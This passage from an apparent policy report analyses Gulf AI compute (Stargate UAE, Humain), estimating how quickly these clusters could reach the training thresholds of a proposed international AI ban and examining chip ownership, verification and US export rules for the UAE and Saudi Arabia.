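These times depend on the assumed arithmetic precision and utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, and 50 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 chips need two years instead of five to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi needs 46 days instead of 116 to reach 10^27. Lower utilisation, which is common when very large numbers of chips work together, would lengthen the times. At 30 per cent utilisation, the 116 days would become 154.

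The table also assumes that every chip works on the same training run, but Stargate UAE is supposed to spend much of its time serving customers. If nine-tenths of the chips in the first phase kept serving customers, the rest could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, but would take more than three years to reach 10^27.

The shortest times are unrealistic because a training run can use only a limited number of chips at once. In each step, the chips divide a batch of text among themselves, process it and combine the results before the next step can begin. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a run at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where most of the training used batches of 1,200 passages. Each group of eight Nvidia H200 chips processed three passages, which implies 400 groups, or 3,200 chips. The 100,000 chips planned for the first phase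 of Stargate UAE would make 12,500 such groups, far more than the 1,200 passages in each batch.

With batches of that size, a single run could use at most about a tenth of the cluster, so 28 hours is a more realistic minimum for 10^24 FLOP than three hours. The cluster could train several models at once, and in 116 days it could do the equivalent of a thousand banned runs.

Under the draft, a member state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A 28-hour training run could be nearly over by the time they got in, even if someone reported it as soon as it started. Occasional inspections would therefore not be enough for a cluster of this size. The draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites, but only members would have to accept it.

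### Why a small share can still matter

The first phase of Stargate UAE will have only about 0.4 per cent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2026. This small share is less reassuring under a ban than in a race, where a developer with so little compute would fall behind. Under a ban, the other developers have stopped, and the host state only has to pass a fixed threshold. Ten thousand H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, however many the rest of the world has.

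Scher and colleagues argue that a regime should not ignore existing chips, as some people suggest it could because new production will soon dwarf the old stock. They write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", and that a data centre able to train a dangerous model remains able to do so however many others are built. The same reasoning applies to a host state that stays outside the regime.

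A country's share also changes whenever analysts revise the world total. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world stock of just over 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's estimate four months later was a third higher. That revision cut the UAE's share by a quarter but did not change how much training its planned chips could do.

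Better algorithms could make the same chips more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a level that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years. The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years, a frozen stock of 253,000 H100-equivalents would be as useful for training as about 6.8 million are today.

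This trend is an average over past years, and it depends on research that the draft would restrict, so the compute needed would fall more slowly if the restrictions worked. But progress also comes in jumps. According to the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A regime might get little warning of another such jump.

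Selling large clusters to new host states, as in the Gulf, also makes verification harder because it increases the number of governments that a regime needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that concentrating chips in few countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part.

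### Finding the chips

The coalition would start with the largest clusters. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would locate every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Finding the rest would take two years. Investigators would combine owners' reports with sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and tips from whistleblowers.

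The big Gulf sites would be easy to find, since satellite images show even unfinished halls. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Those small clusters matter under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because about 80 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run in a year. Less than half a rack, or 32 GB300 chips, provides that much computing power, so someone who removed one rack from a campus of 1,400 racks would have more than enough.

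Electricity data would help less to find hidden chips in the Gulf than in most places. A large data centre uses about as much power as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting such plants for hidden chips. The Gulf has some of the world's largest smelters and desalination plants. A single rack uses too little power to stand out.

Sales records are a better guide to small clusters, but smuggling leaves gaps in them. The draft's commentary estimates that between 100,000 and one million H100s have already been smuggled into China. To find a few missing racks in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, a regime would need local police, customs officers and company records. It could locate the main campuses without the host government's help, but probably not all the hardware removed from them.

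### What Gulf developers have trained

Developing a powerful model takes chips, data, good algorithms and people who can keep thousands of chips working on one task for weeks. Such people are scarce. Scher and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors and OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement lists 470 contributors. David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. If few such people work in the Gulf, its chips might pose less risk than one would expect from their number.

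The models that the two countries have already trained allow a rough test. A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust it.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute |
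|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI, UAE | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2 Horizon, largest version (2026) | MBZUAI, UAE | 375 billion, of which 23 billion work on each token | Unknown | 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it used as many tokens as K2-V2 |
| ALLaM 7B (2024) | Saudi data and AI authority | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |

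The UAE passed the draft's limit in 2023 with Falcon-180B, going by figures in *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (2025), a survey of language models for transport systems. The Technology Innovation Institute, the government research body in Abu Dhabi that developed it, has since concentrated on smaller models. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and the Arabic versions go up to 34 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII's Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP, and one with 34 billion would need about 5 trillion.

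Training K2-V2 took about six times the banned amount of compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, the main part of the training would have lasted about seven weeks on 3,200 chips. Those chips would provide only 1.3 per cent of the compute planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. In January 2026, MBZUAI, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2 (MBZUAI, 2026). The university's newest models are the six in the K2 Horizon series, which it launched in September (MBZUAI, 2026).

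Data and software were not serious obstacles. Most of the training text for *K2-V2* came from public web pages. The rest included scientific papers, code, and questions and answers generated by a small open model from the French company Mistral. The team adapted Nvidia's openly available training software. It also published its data, methods and training history, so developers in Saudi Arabia or elsewhere can follow the same process.

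K2 Horizon is a capable model, but it does not match the best. Its model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, reports a score of 32 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 39 to 41 per cent for three closed American models. The gap is wider on a set of research-level physics problems, at 9 per cent against 17 to 23. None of the three is its maker's strongest model. However, K2 Horizon scores 31 on the independent intelligence index in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, well above the median of 18 for comparable models.

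Some of the expertise and hardware behind these models is outside the UAE. The Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. A May 2025 press release from Amazon says the Falcon models were trained on its cloud infrastructure. If the United States and France joined a regime like the one in the draft, they would have to stop people on their territory from helping with prohibited research, and inspectors would monitor Amazon's chips in member states. The UAE would then depend more on its domestic staff and chips.

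Saudi Arabia has less of a record of training AI models. Its data and AI authority trained a small version of ALLaM from scratch with about a fifth of the banned amount of compute, and built larger versions on Meta's Llama 2. Humain launched its chat service in August 2025 with a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, whose training compute is unknown.

A shortage of talent would therefore not prevent a training run of 10^24 FLOP, at least in the UAE. It is more likely to prevent one of 10^27 FLOP, which is about 160 times the compute used for K2-V2. No developer in the Gulf is known to have attempted anything close to that. Running 100,000 chips on one task is much harder than running 3,200, but a rich state can hire people who have done it, and foreign tenants such as OpenAI already employ them.

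The UAE's researchers would matter even without the chips, because this draft would require members to restrict research that makes general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train. MBZUAI presents K2 Horizon's new architecture as a way to improve reasoning without extra computation, and releases its code and methods for anyone to use. If the UAE did not join, its researchers could keep publishing such improvements, and covert projects elsewhere could adopt them.

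### A limit a thousand times looser

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and an AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the first phase of Stargate UAE could reach the training cap in 116 days, and a single system running on the whole cluster would be at the speed cap.

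Small clusters do not matter under Aguirre's training cap, because a developer would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents to exceed it within a year, compared with 80 under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Humain's current cloud would take 67 years. The 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for each country in November 2025 would take 11 months if all were GB300s and were used for nothing else. The capacity Humain plans for August 2027 could exceed the cap in six months.

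Such a run would also be easier to notice, because the operator of Stargate UAE would have to take a 200 MW cluster away from its customers for 116 days. The full cluster would need only two weeks for the same run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if current trends hold, the largest training run around the end of 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The full Abu Dhabi cluster would have four-fifths of that.

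The looser cap leaves less room for error because developers could train far more capable models before reaching it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the cap after four years would achieve as much as one with 81 times the computing power at the start. Scher and colleagues would consider that too dangerous. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins.

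The choice of limit also determines how unusual the Gulf states are. Many universities and companies around the world have 80 H100-equivalents, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP would need almost every country to take part, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Far fewer countries have 80,000 H100-equivalents, so a regime with a cap of 10^27 FLOP could concentrate on a short list of host states. The UAE would be on that list as soon as the first phase of Stargate UAE is running, and Saudi Arabia would join it in 2027 if Humain installs the chips it has planned.

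## Who owns, runs and uses the chips

The chips in Stargate UAE will be in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE government may have little say in what they are used for, because OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster and both must obey American law. A regime designer who counted all of the cluster's computing power as Emirati would overstate what the UAE can do with it at present, but counting it as American would be just as misleading, since G42 is constructing the buildings and the Emirati state controls the land, the electricity and the police.

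### Five kinds of control

Five parties have some control over a large data centre, although one company can fill several of the roles.

| Role | What it controls | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Land, permits, the grid, police and courts | Can stop any run by cutting the power |
| Building owner | Halls, cooling, doors and guards | Can switch machines off or let people in to them |
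| Chip owner | The hardware | Chooses who may rent it and gets it back when a lease ends |
| Operator | Administrator accounts and the software that assigns jobs to chips | Can start or stop a run, and can usually detect a large one |
| Customer | The model, the data and the training code | Decides what the rented chips compute |

A host state could stop a training run much more easily than it could start one. It could halt a run within minutes by cutting off the electricity, without knowing anything about AI. To start one, it would need working chips, administrator accounts, training software and people who know how to use them. In normal times, a limit on training therefore depends mostly on the operator and the customer. In a dispute, the host state might matter more, because its police could lock the operator out of the building.

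How much an operator can see depends on its contract with the customer. If the customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, the operator may see only how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. That is enough to notice a training run on 100,000 chips, but perhaps not to tell what the customer is training. The customer may also be a cloud company that rents chips in Riyadh and sublets them to a start-up in another country, so the end user may be several contracts away from the owner.

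### Stargate UAE

*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), an official Emirati account of the launch, lists three partners in the project besides its builder, G42, and its operators, OpenAI and Oracle. They are Nvidia, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Cisco, which supplies network equipment and security. Cisco joined by signing a memorandum of understanding with the others, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Such memoranda usually record intentions and leave binding terms to later contracts.

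G42 probably holds the buildings through Khazna, which it owns with MGX. Khazna had a capacity of nearly 450 MW in May 2025, according to The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres*, so the full cluster would more than triple Khazna's capacity.

The chips most likely belong to G42 as well. Epoch AI lists G42 as their "likely" owner and OpenAI as their user. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That suggests G42 was buying chips for the cluster. But G42's licence then covered only about a third of the first phase, and Epoch thinks Oracle may be a buyer too.

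If G42 owns the chips, it will keep them when OpenAI's lease ends, whereas if Oracle owns them, an American company will decide who uses them next. None of the partners appears to have published the contracts, so outsiders do not know how long OpenAI's lease runs, who may end it early or whether G42's staff have administrator accounts.

The UAE will also be a customer. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promises to make ChatGPT available nationwide and to help the government use its tools in health care, energy, education and transport. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If the UAE cut the power in a dispute with OpenAI, some of its own ministries might lose a service they relied on.

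Gulf investors may soon also own part of OpenAI, the tenant. Lee (2026) reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, that funds in the region were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. Such a stake would not normally let an investor direct OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi, but it would give the Emirati state or its neighbours a financial interest in both the landlord and the tenant.

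### The chips promised in May 2025

The two governments have published little about how they will divide the campus. When they unveiled it on 15 May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The computing power would be for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services) and "approved cloud service providers". The governments also promised to improve know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who is renting its chips. The announcement did not give the number of chips or identify who would approve the providers. Neither government appears to have published the framework behind it, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

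The well-known numbers come from press reports. Two days before the unveiling, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Their sources stressed that negotiations were continuing and the terms could change. In September 2026, TNW still gave 500,000 a year as the upper limit, but no official document has confirmed that figure.

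If all 500,000 chips were GB300s, they would supply about 1.27 million H100-equivalents a year. G42's fifth would supply 253,000, as much as the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. Hawkins and colleagues also reported that G42 could buy 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal, about four times what it could have bought under the Biden administration's rules. At that rate of 253,000 a year, G42 would get only about 760,000 in three years. The two reports are consistent only if the deal lasts longer than three years or newer, faster chips make up much of the total.

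An 80:20 split in favour of American companies divides the chips by buyer, so it doesn't determine who controls or uses them. G42 may buy chips and lease them all to OpenAI, and an American company may buy chips and rent them to Emirati customers. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* predicted that American customers would "consume and sell" the computing power from G42's facility. They could sell it to companies in any country.

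G42's reported share of the chips may also be too small for the planned gigawatt cluster. The full gigawatt would need about 340,000 chips if the last 800 MW powered Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and each chip used as much power as in Humain's plans. That is more than three years of G42's reported share, and Epoch expects the cluster to be complete in January 2028. Oracle or another American company will therefore have to buy some of the chips, or G42 will have to buy more than its fifth. The US rule of July 2026 does not limit how many chips G42 may buy, so the reported split may no longer apply.

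In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI describes the investments in the two countries as paired but does not say how much the UAE will invest in the United States. Estimates of the Abu Dhabi cluster's cost range from about $20 billion, in early reports, to Epoch's $37.9 billion. If the UAE invested the same amount in the American data centres, that would be less than 3 per cent of the $1.4 trillion it had already pledged to invest in the United States. OpenAI's American data centres would then depend partly on Emirati money.

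### G42's break with China

American officials distrusted G42 for years before they agreed to sell it chips on this scale. Intelligence agencies warned that its work with Huawei and other Chinese companies could give China a route to American technology, according to the news article *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. In 2023 a congressional committee urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, citing its Chinese partners and its employees who had come from companies connected to the Chinese government. G42 denied any ties to China's government or military.

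G42 then removed the equipment of Huawei, its main Chinese supplier, from its operations to get an American partner. It moved computing work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments, the first of its kind. The full text of this assurance agreement does not appear to be public, so it is hard to judge how strong the audit rights are. They might cover all of G42's data centres or only the products that Microsoft supplies.

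In the May 2025 deal, the UAE went further and agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China, and John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, told a congressional hearing that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut the ties.

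Helberg was defending chip sales that his own government had approved, so his assurance is weaker than an independent finding. Some parts of the break are also easier to confirm than others. An inspector can look for Huawei equipment in a server hall, but inspecting the building cannot show whether its engineers still share their work with former colleagues in China.

The Chinese ties would be less of a problem in an AI restriction regime that included China. G42's conduct since 2023 would still be relevant. The company replaced a major supplier and admitted a foreign company's auditors to keep its access to chips, so it might also accept a regime's inspectors if that kept the chips coming.

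### An American owner for G42

G42's next concession may be to give American investors a share of its ownership. In July 2026 Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling them some shares. On 3 September Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported a day later that the talks had extended to giving American investors a majority stake. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks, and Bloomberg's sources said the company had made no final decision. It does not appear to have announced a sale since.

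G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence only until April 2027, unless they become American companies or the US government approves them again. The rule in the Federal Register does not define an American company. G42 already has American shareholders in Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but Sheikh Tahnoon controls it.

An American majority shareholder could normally appoint most of the board, replace the managers and inspect the accounts. Washington could give that shareholder orders and prosecute its executives if they disobeyed. A new company registered in the United States would come under American courts, but Sheikh Tahnoon would still make the decisions if he kept control of it. If the company held only the chips, G42's engineers, models and buildings would remain outside it.

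American companies also have to obey export controls, and Washington can change the rules for them, so TNW goes too far in arguing that ownership would turn a licence into "a property right". The Emirati government could make its own demands, such as a veto over anything that affected national security or government data. An American buyer would also take on the risk of further Iranian attacks.

Such a sale would benefit a regime that included the United States, because it would bring G42's chips under a member's law even if the UAE never joined. It would not cover chips that the Emirati state bought for itself, and under the July 2026 rule even the armed forces can buy them without a licence. Officials are considering a military data centre inside a mountain, where the state could fill all five roles and no American company would need to help run it. No such purchase by the state is publicly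 known.

### Humain and its tenants

Humain combines more of the roles of owner, operator and user than G42 does at Stargate UAE. It owns and runs a cloud and develops models that can run on it. Its November 2026 loan for chips indicates it plans to own hardware as well as buildings. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its parent, the Public Investment Fund.

The foreign companies in Saudi Arabia's projects play different roles. AMD and Cisco mainly supply equipment. In August, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that the kingdom was adding capacity with both. xAI and the unnamed American company in Humain's October plan would be customers. Amazon was due to launch its own Saudi cloud service in 2026, and it usually owns and runs the hardware behind such services.

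Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 MW of capacity at Humain's Oxagon campus. The campus is planned to have 360 MW in total and to open in phases from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius would probably install and run its own chips there and rent them out. The Netherlands is a supplier state, so if it joined a regime, Dutch law could restrict what Nebius allowed its customers to do in Saudi Arabia.

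| Project | Building owner | Chip owner | Operator | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | G42, probably through Khazna | Probably G42, perhaps partly Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and its users |
| Humain's cloud, about 35 MW by 2027 | Probably Humain | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies |
| Humain's 50 MW for an American company | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Not public | Not public |
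| xAI's data centre, at least 500 MW | Probably Humain | Not public | Not public | xAI |
| Nebius at Oxagon, up to 50 MW | Humain | Probably Nebius | Probably Nebius | Nebius's cloud customers |
| Amazon's Saudi cloud | Not public | Probably Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers |

These divisions lower the estimate of what Saudi Arabia could train by itself. The 84 MW that Humain plans to add by August 2027 could reach 10^27 FLOP in six months, but 50 MW of that is for the American customer. Humain's own cloud would have about 35 MW, or some 63,000 H100-equivalents, and would take 15 months to do the same run. Under a loose cap, Saudi Arabia might therefore not have to be on the list of critical host states in 2027 if the American customer kept control of its share. The division makes no difference under a strict cap, because Humain's own cloud could still reach 10^24 FLOP in half a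 day.

Saudi Arabia has also kept more of its Chinese partners than the UAE has. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the UAE had committed to American chips, while Saudi Arabia had warmer relations with Chinese firms, including a deal for Beijing-based Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom. Humain's chief executive said at the time that the company's existing data centres and those under construction had sold out. A year later its AI cloud was running on 1.1 MW, so the claim is weak evidence of how much capacity foreign customers will control.

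### What the host could take

Suppose the United States joined a regime, the UAE did not, and Washington ordered OpenAI to stop training in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI would have to comply. It could stop its computing jobs remotely, delete its software and withdraw its staff, but the chips would remain in a building G42 built. If G42 also owned the chips, it could find a new tenant or use them itself, and the Emirati government would not have to seize anything.

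Someone with physical access to a server can usually wipe it and install new software. Running the cluster without OpenAI and Oracle would be harder. Researchers at MBZUAI have trained a model on about 3,200 chips, roughly 3 per cent of the 100,000 planned for the first phase. They or G42 could probably get part of the cluster working within weeks and repeat a training run of that size. A run on most of the chips would take much longer to prepare and might fail without foreign engineers.

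The UAE might also gain access to a finished model. OpenAI has to keep copies of its models in Abu Dhabi to answer users' questions from data centres there. It can encrypt the stored copies and hold the keys abroad, but the chips can only run a decrypted model. A state that obtained a copy of a leading model would not need to train one, and a limit on training would not stop it from using the copy. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will run its strongest models in Abu Dhabi.

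Governments have taken foreign-owned equipment before. When European sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines in 2022, a new Russian law let the airlines re-register the aircraft and keep flying them. Several hundred jets stayed in Russia, although their owners had valid contracts and European law supported their claims. Arbitrators can award compensation in such cases, often years later, but they cannot repossess the equipment.

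Saudi Arabia took over the oil company Aramco in stages, buying a quarter of it from its American owners in 1973 and the rest by 1980. The American companies went on providing staff and buying oil. A Gulf government that wanted more control over its data centres would be more likely to follow that example than Russia's, because it would want to keep the engineers and customers.

If the UAE seized the chips, Washington could freeze its investments in the United States in retaliation. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register values the UAE's direct investment there at more than $1 trillion. That figure probably includes other holdings or pledges, but even a tenth of it would be about three times the cost of Stargate UAE. Seizure would also frighten off the foreign companies that the Gulf states have tried to attract for decades by presenting themselves as safe havens. Seizure becomes more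 plausible if the UAE government believes that the chips are vital to its security or that the United States has already abandoned it.

The government could take quieter steps that would harm it much less, such as delaying visas for American technicians, demanding a share of the capacity for its own agencies or having G42 refuse to renew a lease. Saudi Arabia reportedly took a step of this kind in May 2026, when it refused to let American forces use its bases. Each step could look like an ordinary commercial or administrative disagreement, so a regime might struggle to decide when to respond.

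The host's physical control could also help a regime. If the UAE were a member and an American company started a forbidden run in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati authorities could cut power to the data centre even if Washington did nothing. They would also decide whether foreign inspectors could enter the country, so while OpenAI could open its records to a regime without asking the UAE, it could not guarantee visas for Chinese inspectors.

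## What US export rules require of buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

US export rules mainly determine which companies in the Gulf may receive advanced AI chips. Since November 2026 they also restrict which foreign customers may rent those chips in bulk. No published US rule limits the size or kind of model that an approved company may train. Emirati ministries, G42 and eight American companies can now receive these chips in the UAE without a licence, while orders for Saudi Arabia still appear to need one.

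### How the Gulf came under chip licensing

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country's groups largely determine what an exporter may ship there without a licence. Group A contains friendly countries. Group D contains countries that raise a particular concern, such as missile technology (D:4), or are under a US arms embargo (D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). A country can belong to several groups at once.

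The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China. Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the US government had begun to require licences for some customers in the Middle East as well. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, made this a general requirement. Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country in country groups D:1 (national security), D:4 or D:5, unless it was also in one of two favoured groups, A:5 and A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were covered because both were in D:4, a list meant to slow the spread of missiles. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6.

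BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800. The 2023 rule put chips that score 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled class, and the Nvidia chips in the Gulf's plans all score far above that.

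Exporters also needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by building its data centre in a country outside Group D. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates this test to November 2023 and notes that BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it was still in force. The BIS guidance also allowed data centres that might hold unlicensed chips to keep using them until further notice.

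### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including all the other supplier states, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and most other countries were in the middle tier, with these ceilings:

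| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Ceiling, in H100s | Time to 10^27 FLOP with that many |
|---|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | About 1,700 a year | 47 years |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in the country together, 2025–2027 | About 50,000 | 19 months |
| The same buyers, if their government signed a security agreement with Washington | About 100,000 | 10 months |
| One pre-approved company, by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 | 3 months |

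The times are based on an assumed 40 per cent utilisation. According to a press report, G42 could buy about four times as much under Trump's deal as under Biden's rules. The baseline for that comparison is probably the ceiling of 320,000.

Under a separate route, a pre-approved American or allied cloud company could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-tier country. For the full Stargate UAE cluster to stay within that share, its operator would have needed about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide, more than the 20 million that manufacturers had sold to all customers by the end of 2025. The first phase could have gone ahead under these rules, but the full one-gigawatt cluster almost certainly could not.

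Pre-approval built on an earlier rule, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which let trusted operators of foreign data centres receive chips without a new licence for each order. Under the Diffusion Rule, these operators would also have had to meet published standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. Because the standards were published, outsiders could have read what the US required of a data centre in Abu Dhabi, even if they could not have checked whether it complied.

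The Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. It covered unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters would have needed permission to send these models' weights to many countries. The control could also apply to a model trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which might have included one trained in Abu Dhabi.

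BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Trump was in Riyadh that day, on his way to the launch of the Abu Dhabi campus. The decision freed the Gulf states from the rule's ceilings, but they still needed licences because BIS kept enforcing the 2023 requirement for D:4 countries. BIS did not remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations until November 2026.

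### The licences of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but the department does not appear to have published the terms.

Outsiders therefore do not know whether the two companies have to report their customers, admit American inspectors or keep certain staff away from the machines. The standards in the Diffusion Rule suggest what BIS might ask for, but the department had already abandoned that rule and may have negotiated quite different terms with each company.

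The ceiling is the clearest of the known terms. If it counts compute rather than individual chips, a buyer that chose a faster model would get fewer chips. The ceiling is about 89,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed in total for ordinary licensed buyers in either country over three years without a government agreement.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

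A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes A:5 as the group with the most favourable access to licence exceptions.

On its own, that move would have ended chip licensing for the whole country, because BIS was enforcing the requirement only for countries in Group D and for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS therefore kept a separate requirement for the UAE. An exporter needs a licence unless the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) and all the end users are UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list. The text in the Federal Register divides recipients as follows:

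| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under a standing authorisation | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No | None |
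| State-owned companies, government contractors and other unlisted buyers | Licence | No | None |

The standing authorisation, called Strategic Trade Authorization, replaces individual licences for certain military, space and industrial goods, on conditions that include record-keeping. The American companies can use it to import thermal cameras and other security equipment for their data centres. An exporter must still check that the item, the end use and every party qualify, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

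The rule lets approved recipients receive chips without a licence. Most Emirati companies gained nothing, so Squire Patton Boggs fairly objects to some press reports' description of the whole package as licence-free trade with the UAE. The firm says that the rule only widens access to exceptions and that BIS must approve recipients by name, but the rule approves government agencies as a class without naming them.

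The rule does not limit how many chips an approved recipient may receive. Its list of approved recipients gives no address for G42 or Core42, so the list does not tie their chips to a particular site. If the UAE spreads its data centres around the country, G42 will not need a new approval for each building.

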